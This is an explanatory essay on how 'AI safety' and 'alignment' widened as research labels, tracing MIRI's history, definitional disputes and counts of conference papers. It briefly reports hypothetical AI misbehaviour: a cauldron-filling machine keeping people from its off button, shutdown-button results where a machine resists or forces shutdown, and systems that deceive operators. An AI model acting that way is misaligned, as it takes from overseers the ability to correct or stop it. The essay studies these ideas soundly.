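# How research labels such as "AI safety" and "alignment" expand to cover unrelated work

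## What a research label is and how it can spread

A research label is a name, such as "cancer research", "nanotechnology" or "AI safety", under which people fund, publish, teach and count research. Labels often come to cover much more than they did at first, and people then argue about whether the newer work belongs. This is happening now with "AI safety" and "alignment", two labels for research on making artificial intelligence do what people want without causing harm.

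"Alignment" has at least three quite different uses. In machine translation it means working out which words or sentences in one language correspond to which in another. A translation program learns from the same text in two languages, and it first has to find the matching parts. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) traces the standard word-matching models to 1993. These models use the probability that one word translates another and a penalty that depends on where the words stand in their sentences, and the program looks for the most probable matching overall. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* applies the same idea to whole sentences, giving a high probability to a matching that pairs each English sentence with a good French translation and a low probability to one that leaves an English sentence unpaired.

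In research on advanced AI, alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or operators intend. Soares (2017) described the problem as aligning "smarter-than-human AI with operators' goals".

The word "alignment" also covers adjustments to the style of a chatbot's answers. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), which has "human alignment" in its subtitle, includes an experiment that aligns a chat model to keep the length of its answers between a set minimum and maximum. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses simulated users who dislike emojis, long lists, or answers that begin with "Good question."

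Research on French sentences is easy to tell apart from research on superhuman machines. It is harder to say how the chatbot work relates to Soares's problem, because the two share some methods as well as a word.

A research label is the name of a research programme, which is a body of work with a shared aim and shared problems. Not everyone who works on those problems has to use the label, and people working on other problems can adopt it. The choice of label has practical effects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, which research trends they take seriously, and which people the public and politicians treat as experts.

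### What the two programmes set out to do

Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term prospects of AI, used a toy example of a machine tasked with filling a cauldron, which a person may need to suspend by pressing a button. If the machine's only goal is a full cauldron, it has a reason to keep the person away from the button, because it can't fill the cauldron while suspended. This is a nuisance when the machine only fills cauldrons, but it could be an irreversible disaster with a system that can outplan its operators.

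Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, was concerned with similar stakes. In an interview with Filan (2021), he discussed why advanced AI might pose an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future) and what safer systems would look like. His note to people seeking research funding, *AI alignment topics*, defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". The funding was for work on irreversible, unintended effects on society's course rather than short-term problems.

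In its narrow sense, alignment is about what a system is trying to do, not how competent it is. A human assistant who books the wrong train because he misheard is still aligned, but one who does it to collect a commission is misaligned, and would do more harm if he were cleverer.

The written aim of "AI safety" was broader. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an influential 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which was about reducing "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real-world AI systems. That aim doesn't require a superhuman machine or a catastrophe. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini also find that AI safety researchers often speak and act as if the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems. A person can therefore appeal to either the broad written aim or the narrower one followed in practice as the original.

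### Five things that look like expansion

If a database search for "alignment" finds ten times as many papers as a decade earlier, at least five things could explain the increase.

In the simplest case, the word "alignment" has two unrelated senses. A search for it can return papers on matching French and English sentences, but an increase in those papers is not evidence of a change in research on AI systems' goals. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) opens its chapter on alignment with a warning that the word's meaning has changed across domains and over time.

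Or the programme may really have grown, with more people working on its original problems. Membrane science since the 1970s looks like an example. According to *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013), promises about membranes made room for the field, dedicated research and development followed, and working functions gradually came after.

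Redirection is a change in what people study, in response to money, prestige or new problems. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) describes established cancer researchers who changed their agendas to include oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York shifted from immunology to molecular biology and hired accordingly. These researchers changed more than the label on their work, since they had to run new experiments, learn new skills and buy new equipment.

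Relabelling gives existing work a new name and leaves the work itself unchanged. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for what they regarded as surface science. Rip and Voß note that neither the press release nor the acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology. The prize became a highlight of nanotechnology's official history only later.

Finally, a label can spread when someone widens its definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, even when the researchers have never called it AI safety. A new definition can add a whole literature at once, without the consent of anyone working in it, whereas relabelling adds one project at a time.

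The measured amount of AI safety research depends a good deal on how "AI safety" is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to assign each of 69,290 conference papers to exactly one class, and they call their definitions the main design decision in the study. They classed work on discrimination and privacy loss as "AI ethics", and work on guarding highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as "AI safety". By these definitions, safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, many of the same ethics papers would count as safety papers, so the share would be higher in every year, and the rise might be steeper or flatter.

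Real cases usually mix several of the five. Fujimura reports that the US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, while funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. The agency's database had no oncogene category before 1983, so some of the increase could have come from clerks learning to use a new keyword. Some certainly came from researchers who changed direction. Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the agency's support for work on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. These figures don't show how many of the projects were new, how many had changed course and how many had only changed their description.

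### When is work "unrelated"?

To say that a label has expanded to cover unrelated work, one has to pick a baseline, which is the earlier meaning or aim that the work is compared with. People who disagree about whether a paper belongs under a label have often picked different baselines.

Whether the work on chatbot manners is close to the centre of alignment depends on the definition. Teaching a model to drop its emojis is far from Soares's aim, since emojis don't threaten an operator's control. The same work is close to the centre of the field for Xiao and Zhu, who define alignment as fitting a model's outputs to human expectations. They even count prompting, the writing of better instructions for a finished model, as a form of alignment that needs no training. If the older meaning in language processing is the standard, the translators have a better claim to the word than Soares, whose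 usage came later.

The people who worried about advanced AI from the start don't entirely settle what "alignment" means either. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, as defining alignment in terms of what the people building AI systems are seeking to achieve. Read literally, this means a company that seeks shorter answers and gets them has aligned its chatbot. The essay makes a similar complaint, that the builders are mostly private companies whose goals are not everybody's. The assumption that the system is very capable and that failure could be permanent separates Soares's problem from product design, but a short definition easily omits it.

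Once the baseline is fixed, three tests help to decide how a piece of work stands to it.

- The aim test: does the work share the original aim?
- The consequence test: would its results change what people in the original programme do?
- The counterfactual test: would researchers have done the work in the same form if the label had not existed?

Stated aims are weak evidence because an author can add a sentence about catastrophic risk to any introduction. Consequences are better evidence but can take years to appear. The counterfactual can't be observed directly, so one has to look for indirect evidence, such as an earlier version of the project under another name. A "yes" on the counterfactual test shows that the label made no difference to the work, which points to relabelling or a widened definition rather than redirection. It doesn't show that the work is unrelated to the label.

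The three can differ for a single paper. Suppose a chatbot company's customers complain about padded answers, and its researchers publish "Aligning Answer Length with User Preferences". They trace the padding to the reward model, a scoring program that learns from human ratings and then guides the chatbot's training. Human raters had slightly preferred longer answers, often because those answers contained more information. The reward model learned to give points for length itself, so the chatbot learned to ramble. The rambling stops after the researchers retrain the reward model on pairs of answers of equal length.

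With Soares's aim as the baseline, the paper fails the aim test because its purpose was to make customers happier. It plausibly passes the consequence test, because it gives anyone who hopes to control far more capable systems by training them on human judgements a reason to check for one way the scoring program drifts from what the humans meant. On the counterfactual test, the complaints would have led to the same experiments anyway, and a few years earlier the title might have used the term "length control". So readers who all have the facts right can call the paper unrelated, useful alignment research, or old work under a fashionable name.

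In his funding note, Christiano uses a test similar to the consequence test but stricter. He asks for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. The invented paper might well fail this test, because a better reward model improves the product of anyone who uses it.

Christiano has worried that if companies present bland, inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who find those chatbots annoying will turn against alignment itself. Casper, replying to him, accepts the worry but rejects the general idea that existential safety work and near-term work don't overlap. Both can be right, because the public can get the wrong idea of a programme from work that its own members find useful. The consequence test should get the most weight in judging whether the original programme gained anything. The counterfactual test is the better guide to whether money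 and prestige under the label changed what anyone worked on.

### What happens to the original work

When more work comes under a label, the work already there can be diluted or displaced. Dilution means that its share of all work under the label falls, even if its volume holds steady or grows. Displacement means that its volume falls.

Suppose 40 of the 50 papers under a label pursue the original aim in one year, and 60 of 600 do ten years later. The share has dropped from 80% to 10%, which is heavy dilution, but there is 50% more of the original work, so it has not been displaced. If the later figure were 20 of 600, there would be both dilution and displacement. If it were 20 of 25, the share would still be 80%, so there would be displacement without dilution. Dilution alone can still matter, for instance to a student who picks papers under the label at random and now has to read about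 ten to find one that pursues the original aim. But it is not evidence that anyone stopped doing the original work, and people arguing about labels often infer displacement from dilution.

In the cancer research Fujimura studied, the molecular approach took a growing share of the field's commitments, while basic, clinical and epidemiological research with no molecular component continued. Across the field as a whole, this diluted the older approaches, but it's unclear whether they shrank. Displacement looks more likely at Sloan-Kettering, where molecular biologists replaced the old leadership.

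An umbrella term, in Rip and Voß's sense, gathers work on a large scale by connecting varied lines of research to a promise that matters to policymakers and society. For example, talk of "the ageing society" justifies a label such as "ageing research" in place of the more disciplinary "biogerontology". Researchers on very different projects can then claim that their work is relevant to the same public problem.

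Fujimura defines a bandwagon as many people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Early commitments make later ones easier and more attractive, and by her account, researchers in 1984 were joining the oncogene bandwagon primarily because it was a bandwagon. An umbrella term can grow without anyone under it changing their work, whereas joining a bandwagon usually means learning to do something new.

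## How "AI safety" and "alignment" changed meaning

The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" broadened in different ways. Researchers worried about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, chose "alignment" in 2014 as the name for the problem they were working on. Companies building chatbots adopted the term years later. "Safety" already had an established meaning in engineering when the superintelligence researchers began to apply it to AI.

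### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, which he called "Friendly AI". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes Friendly AI as a system that is generally benevolent and whose actions, on the whole, benefit humanity. The institute later turned from trying to build advanced AI to studying its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares went on to run.

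By 2014 MIRI wanted a more neutral name than "Friendly AI", which suggested that the whole problem was to give a machine good values. The institute also worked on how a machine should reason and how people could correct it. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a member of MIRI recalls that drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI also preferred "alignment" to "value alignment", because it didn't want people to mistake teaching a machine values for the whole problem.

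It's unclear who came up with the word. The same MIRI member remembers Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggesting it to the institute that year. But when another participant in the discussion asked Russell at an event, he denied having coined it. Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) came out on 14 November, between the dates of MIRI's two drafts. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, he warned that a machine's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The timing is consistent with the word coming from Russell, but MIRI had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". Describing goals as aligned is ordinary English, and people may have done it for some time before anyone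 thought of it as the name of a field.

MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), describes a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned". The short form omits both the superhuman system and human interests.

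Much of the agenda is about the word "reliably". Soares and Fallenstein describe a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned a circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. To avoid such surprises in far more capable machines, they wanted a theory of how a machine should learn about the world and make decisions. So from the beginning, the label covered a good deal besides choosing a machine's goals.

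*AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article on the reference website Arbital, defined the term more broadly still, as all research on developing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky treated "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for complicated ideas that people were still debating. He even included the debate over how quickly an AI might become more capable in alignment theory, although that is a question of forecasting.

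### Which meaning came first?

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined alignment narrowly: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He preferred this definition because a broader one would include problems he thought were less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

Christiano acknowledged that other definitions were broader, and his own usage had changed several times. He had earlier described the problem as part of "the AI control problem", and had used "alignment" for building systems that share human values. His funding note, from 2017 or earlier, was about advancing human interests in general. By his 2021 interview with Filan, he had the more specific term "intent alignment". Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a literature survey from December 2018, found no single accepted definition, although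 Christiano's had gained some acceptance.

Some researchers who prefer the broad sense think Christiano narrowed the meaning of an existing term, probably unintentionally. Their main evidence is Yudkowsky's article, and the funding note also supports them. Christiano replies that the narrow sense is at least as old. The 2014 agenda applied "aligned" to systems with the right goals, and Yudkowsky's article compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction. Christiano also recalls adopting the word in 2017, after someone at MIRI suggested it as a name for the problem of getting an AI to serve the people who build it. Soares's talk that year was also about operators' goals.

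The dates don't clearly favour either side. The Arbital article is dated March 2015, but Yudkowsky updated it in January 2017, so its present wording may be nearly two years newer. The agenda is older, but its definition isn't quite Christiano's. A machine that tries to do what its operator wants, even when that is something terrible, would fit Christiano's definition, but Soares and Fallenstein wouldn't call it aligned. MIRI probably used both senses almost from the start, with "aligned" describing a machine and "alignment" naming everything one would have to study to build it.

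If so, there was no precise original meaning for later users to corrupt. Christiano has made a related objection to the broad definition. Almost everyone in AI thinks their work will help AI to produce good outcomes, including people who study fairness and people who just make systems more capable, so they could all claim to work on alignment. He argues that someone who accepts that definition can't complain when the word drifts. The Arbital definition is therefore a poor baseline, since hardly any later use would count as expansion. Its one real restriction is that the machines must be "sufficiently advanced", and Yudkowsky left that open. The article *AI alignment* by Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers write, still had the broad wording in February 2025.

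### From superintelligence to chatbots

The word "alignment" spread much further after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, explains why. GPT-3 could translate, but it had learned only to predict the next piece of text from the internet, so it didn't reliably follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruit with their French names and leave the last name blank, and GPT-3 would probably fill in "pomme". Developers used alignment techniques to train it to respond to plain requests, which made it a product that anyone could use.

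Krueger recalls that problems he and others had worked on for years went from seeming like nonsense to being central to AI almost overnight. Many AI researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. He points out that this differs from getting them to *want* to do it, because a model can also fail through ignorance. For example, a chatbot might mistranslate "apple" because its training data included very little French. Training it on more French would help it do what its user wants, but this wouldn't be alignment in Christiano's sense, since the chatbot was already trying to do what the user wants. In the looser sense, that training counts as alignment, and so does most of what an AI company does to improve its product.

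"Alignment", the narrower term, has also broadened. Christiano's "intent alignment" is about what a system is trying to do, whereas Krueger's post explains the same term as the AI behaving as intended. Burden and colleagues also define alignment by behaviour, which must accord with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under this definition, a chatbot that follows its company's style guide could be aligned with an institution.

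This change was more than relabelling, because GPT-3 gave Christiano's problem a practical form. It had abilities that it didn't use in the way people wished. Training it to follow instructions is much closer to his definition than matching French and English sentences was. It is further from the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein worried about machines that would deceive their operators and resist correction. Soares noticed the drift, and wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022) that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need another word.

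### The two histories of "AI safety"

Engineers had a definition of safety long before chatbots. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) summarises a safe system as one that doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so they have to judge how much is acceptable, which varies between industries and uses. International standards for electronic systems and for cars rely on this idea of safety.

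Among people worried about superintelligence, "AI safety" usually meant preventing advanced AI from destroying humanity. Krueger, a long-standing member of that group, says in *Alignment and safety, part one* that it adopted the term around 2015 to make its concerns respectable, by putting them together with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues on unintended and harmful behaviour. Krueger's account is one participant's opinion about other people's motives, and the agenda could also be broad because Amodei and colleagues thought that small and large accidents had similar causes.

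Some in the group disliked the term "AI safety". Yudkowsky argued that it made good behaviour sound optional. He said there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" because people already expect a bridge to stay up. Soares complained that people took the term to mean building a machine that was safe because it was useless.

After the broader term "AI safety" caught on, some researchers who wanted a narrower one began to write "AI existential safety". When Krueger became a research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger had written in his 2021 PhD thesis that "alignment" was now more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. About five years later, "alignment" had become the more respectable label, and a researcher told him, "I just do alignment,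 not that crazy safety stuff".

Governments adopted the broad sense of "AI safety" in 2023. Fearnley and Habli report that the British government's discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit covered misuse, loss of control, and harms to society such as bias and labour market disruption. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had asked for a broad definition, and its own list of harms ranged from car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the summit's declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

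Later definitions still differ. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's 2025 definition is broad, while Silva and Oduro's from 2026 leaves out discrimination and privacy. People also disagree about ordinary usage. Krueger finds that "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety, though he notes that the International AI Safety Report covers much more. The LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* starts from nearly the opposite impression, that "AI safety" has come to mean ethical and security concerns in general.

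### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. Fearnley and Habli illustrate it with bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The concept then crept vertically, to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts. It also crept horizontally, to new kinds of cases, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online.

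Haslam saw both benefits and drawbacks in concept creep. A wider concept helps people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also make ordinary experiences look like illnesses and trivialise the worst cases. Later researchers extended the idea to concepts for preventing harm, including safety.

Taking the engineering definition as their baseline, Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has crept in both directions. They count systemic injustice and existential risk as the horizontal additions. Systemic injustice affects whole communities and institutions, for example through hiring software that disadvantages people because of their race or propaganda that undermines trust in elections. They quote a 2023 article in *Science* in which Lazar and Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

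"Safety" has also expanded vertically, to less severe harms, and now includes emotional wellbeing. Safety engineers already considered trauma, and cockpit displays so crowded that a pilot might miss something. AI researchers have since proposed safety tests for a chatbot's effects on its users' mood and mental health, and for offensive or sexual language. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to concern for vulnerable users, because a conversation that mildly affects most people could seriously harm someone who is already unwell. Their point is that these harms used to fall below the threshold for a safety concern, not that they are trivial.

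Existential risk fits the scheme less well. Extinction means everybody dies, and death is a central harm in safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of people's capacity to create meaning. Some scenarios do involve those losses, but extinction differs from an ordinary fatal accident mainly in scale and in how speculative the route to it is. Haslam's vertical creep covers only expansion to milder harms, so his scheme has no obvious place for a concept that expands to include more severe ones.

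Creep also implies that there was originally one concept. Fearnley and Habli compare a definition from engineering with statements by governments, AI researchers and campaigners, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they are following a shift between contexts as well as a change over time. They have reason to connect the contexts, because AI safety researchers often borrow methods from safety engineering, and some describe their field as a special case of it. But Yudkowsky started with superintelligence rather than stretching engineering standards to cover extinction, and the people who shared his worries took up the word "safety" afterwards. For existential risk, it's more accurate to say that two groups with separate concerns came to share a word. Creep better describes what happened with emotional wellbeing, where severe psychological harm already counted and researchers added milder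 kinds.

### Who is the newcomer?

An AI safety session at a 2026 conference might include papers on self-driving cars that hit cyclists, machines that escape human control, biased hiring software, and chatbots that worsen loneliness. By Fearnley and Habli's baseline, the cars are the traditional subject and the other three are additions. Someone who had worked at MIRI in 2014 would consider escape from human control the original subject, cars an addition from around 2015, and bias and loneliness additions as well. Someone who takes the 2016 agenda's broad aim as the baseline could argue that all four belong.

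The meaning of "alignment" has broadened in the same way. Krueger recalls that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models. Compared with the 2014 agenda, work on bias is a later addition, as is content moderation, such as training a chatbot not to produce hate speech. Under Burden and colleagues' definition, a chatbot that avoids hate speech because its company disapproves of such speech is an example of alignment.

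People on opposite sides can therefore each say that the other has taken over their field. Fearnley and Habli quote Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), who regret that attention to existential risk has perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems. Krueger, by contrast, writes of the "dilution" of AI safety by work unrelated to existential risk. Both sides could agree on what has been published. Each has a different older body of work in mind, and the label now covers much more than that work.

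### New harms or new incentives?

Fearnley and Habli's main explanation for creep is that the technology changed. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules within clear limits. A nuclear power plant, for example, was a largely closed system, and engineers understood how it could fail. A chatbot can talk to people about almost anything and adapt to each of them, so it can cause harms that power plant engineers never had to consider. If this is right, the terms' meanings would have widened somewhat even if nobody had gained money or prestige from it.

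The explanation works best for emotional wellbeing. People were not going to become attached to a reactor's control system, so no one tested one for emotional dependence. The explanation works less well for existential risk. Burden and colleagues quote the writer Vernor Vinge, who raised the possible "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993, long before any system could plausibly cause it. Better AI later made such worries easier to take seriously, which may explain why they spread. Bias falls in between. Software can discriminate faster and on a larger scale than a personnel department, but discrimination is an old harm, and efforts to prevent it already had other names.

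People don't have to use an old name for a new harm, either. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist whom Fearnley and Habli quote, compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Employers also discriminate against people and lay them off, but nobody expects the agency to deal with that. So the fact that a technology causes a harm doesn't by itself explain why people call that harm a safety problem. There may be a practical reason to group the harms of AI, since a single language model could insult one user, discriminate against another and help a third commit a crime, and the same developers might have to fix all three problems. That is a reason to have one team handle them, but the team's work could have been called something other than "safety".

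Fearnley and Habli accept that technology isn't the only cause of the change. They call the scope of AI safety "inherently political" because it affects regulation, funding and whose expertise counts. They also mention a proposal from research on concept creep that political actors sometimes broaden a concept on purpose to make a problem seem more serious.

Timing can help separate the two explanations. If researchers begin to study a harm soon after a technology creates it, and call it a safety problem from the start, the technology probably explains much of the label's wider use. It explains much less if they had studied the harm for years under another name and switched when "safety" became a valuable word. Many cases will be mixed, because a successful product can create new harms and make the label more valuable at the same time.

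### Why some words stretch more easily

The word "safety" has positive connotations and a vague meaning. In *Branding: 3 reasons why I prefer "AGI safety" to "AI alignment"*, the researcher Steven Byrnes observes that engineers, politicians and military leaders start nodding when they hear "safety", whereas people hearing "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks.) He also wants a term that includes work that isn't exactly alignment, such as forecasting, or confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. These reasons are sensible, but they apply to everyone else too. People have an incentive to attach a word that pleases politicians to their own projects, and critics will struggle to show that a project doesn't qualify when the word's limits are unclear.

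A technical term such as "corrigible" is harder to apply to unrelated work. Researchers in the same circles call a system corrigible if its overseers can easily correct it. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Soares and others about a machine with a shutdown button. The machine will resist if it places too little value on someone pressing the button, and will try to make people press it if it places too much. Making the machine indifferent doesn't help, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things turn out less than very well. Anyone who claims to have built a corrigible machine has to explain how it avoids these problems, and other researchers can check the explanation. A claim to have made AI "safer" is much harder to refute, since almost any improvement reduces some harm to someone.

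A precise definition keeps a word's meaning stable only among people who have a reason to use that definition. Carmakers have a reason to use the definition of "safety" in the standard for road vehicles, because following the standard often serves as evidence that they have met their legal obligations. Someone writing a paper about chatbots can use the word without reading that standard. "Alignment" had little popular appeal when MIRI chose it, but its meaning still broadened once the word became useful to companies selling language models. MIRI had wanted a neutral word that didn't suggest too much about the solution, and that neutrality made it easy for other people to give the word their own meaning.

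## What conference papers show about the spread

In at least four recent studies, researchers counted papers on AI safety or alignment. Their totals differ widely, mostly because they used different definitions.

### The rise in safety papers

The most detailed figures on growth come from Silva and Oduro, who were investigating whether AI research addresses racism against Black people. They studied 69,290 papers from ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The ethics and society conferences published only 2.5% of the papers.

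Silva and Oduro used the narrow meaning of "safety" in leading AI companies' policies as their baseline. They think this meaning leaves out too much, but they chose it because it determines which risks the companies act on. They sorted research into four classes: safety, ethics, making simpler systems reliable (such as a program that sorts photographs), and general machine learning.

The language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it labeled 3,172 papers as candidates for safety. A second version of the model then rated how central safety was to each candidate. Silva and Oduro dropped the 990 papers in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

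| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences almost tripled in size over this period. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025, but there were 1,282. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, but their share grew only from about 4.6% to 6.0%. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

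To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a language model from a different family. After weighting the samples to represent all the papers, they found that the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note. Most papers passed the second question, so the models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.89 for the first question but only 0.46 for the second.

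One of the two authors then read the papers the models disagreed on, and agreed with the study's own model in 29 of the 34 disputes over side notes. Nobody checked the papers the models agreed on, so the models may share mistakes that went unnoticed. For example, a model built in 2026 might recognise safety research more easily when it uses the vocabulary of 2025 than when it uses that of 2020. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282, but they could easily change the starting count of 34.

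### What the new papers are about

Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, has 422, and training models to behave as people want has 398.

Few papers cover the topics closest to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on testing models for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling systems that may be working against their operators, and one on biological risks. That is 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of the total. The definition covers all of these dangers, so it doesn't explain the low number.

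Some of the other 98.7% may still relate to the worries of people like Soares. Each paper could have only one main topic, so a paper about getting a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus might count as red-teaming rather than biological risk. Another 113 papers are on scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check. That is at least as close to Soares's problem as biological risk is. Interpretability could also pass the consequence test, since being able to read a machine's internal workings would help people catch it being deceptive. Whether many of the 761 papers bring that closer is a matter of judgement that a count can't settle.

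The mix of topics has changed as well. The share of safety papers aimed at understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking, defending, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this to the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and defend. Leaving out the work on understanding models makes the overall rise in safety papers steeper, from 15 papers to about 865. Interpretability therefore doesn't inflate the rise, even though people can study a model's internal workings without any interest in safety.

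Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts described no harm, and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. This is weak evidence about motives, because abstracts are short and the danger may be discussed later in the paper. But it makes the aim test hard to apply to more than a third of the literature.

A broader definition of safety produces a very different list of topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) started from the long tradition of making technology safe, and sorted 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers. A typical problem in this group is a program that learns to classify pictures badly because some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest group was about undesirable behaviour, and included both existential risk and machines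 that resist correction. The dangers that worried the superintelligence researchers are therefore a small part of the peer-reviewed literature under both the companies' narrow definition of safety and the engineers' broad one.

### A smaller share of a larger field

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how a machine should reason and make decisions. It is probably the topic on Silva and Oduro's list closest to MIRI's 2014 agenda. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

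Agent foundations made up 17.6% of the 34 safety papers in 2020, or 6 papers, and 0.6% of the 1,282 in 2025, or about 8. There were 37 papers on the topic over the six years, which leaves about 23 for the four years in between, or roughly six a year. The topic's share fell by a factor of nearly 30 because the total number of safety papers grew, while the number on agent foundations hardly changed. A student picking safety papers at random would have had to read about six to find one on agent foundations in 2020, and about 160 in 2025.

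But agent foundations did not keep up with the conferences' growth. If it had, there would have been about 17 papers on it in 2025 rather than 8. This could be because people who would once have worked on the topic chose something else, or because it has never attracted many people, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

The 2020 figure is also fragile because it depends on only six papers. If the language model had put two of them under another topic, the share that year would have been about 12%, and the number of papers would have doubled by 2025. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Agent foundations may also have grown or shrunk in places they didn't search, such as MIRI's reports and the forums where its researchers post.

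### How the definition changes the count

A literature review usually starts with a search, and the search terms partly determine what it finds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to contain a word about building or running a system, such as "model" or "data". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. They then read these papers and kept only those that gave a need for safe AI as part of their motivation and weren't too specific to one application.

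In machine learning, a "robust" method is often one that still works when the data are messy. A search for "robust" will turn up many papers on noise and outliers, which helps explain why these became the largest group. The search isn't the only reason, because the papers also had to have a safety motive. The review also predates most of the growth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023, and about 85% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers come from 2024 and 2025.

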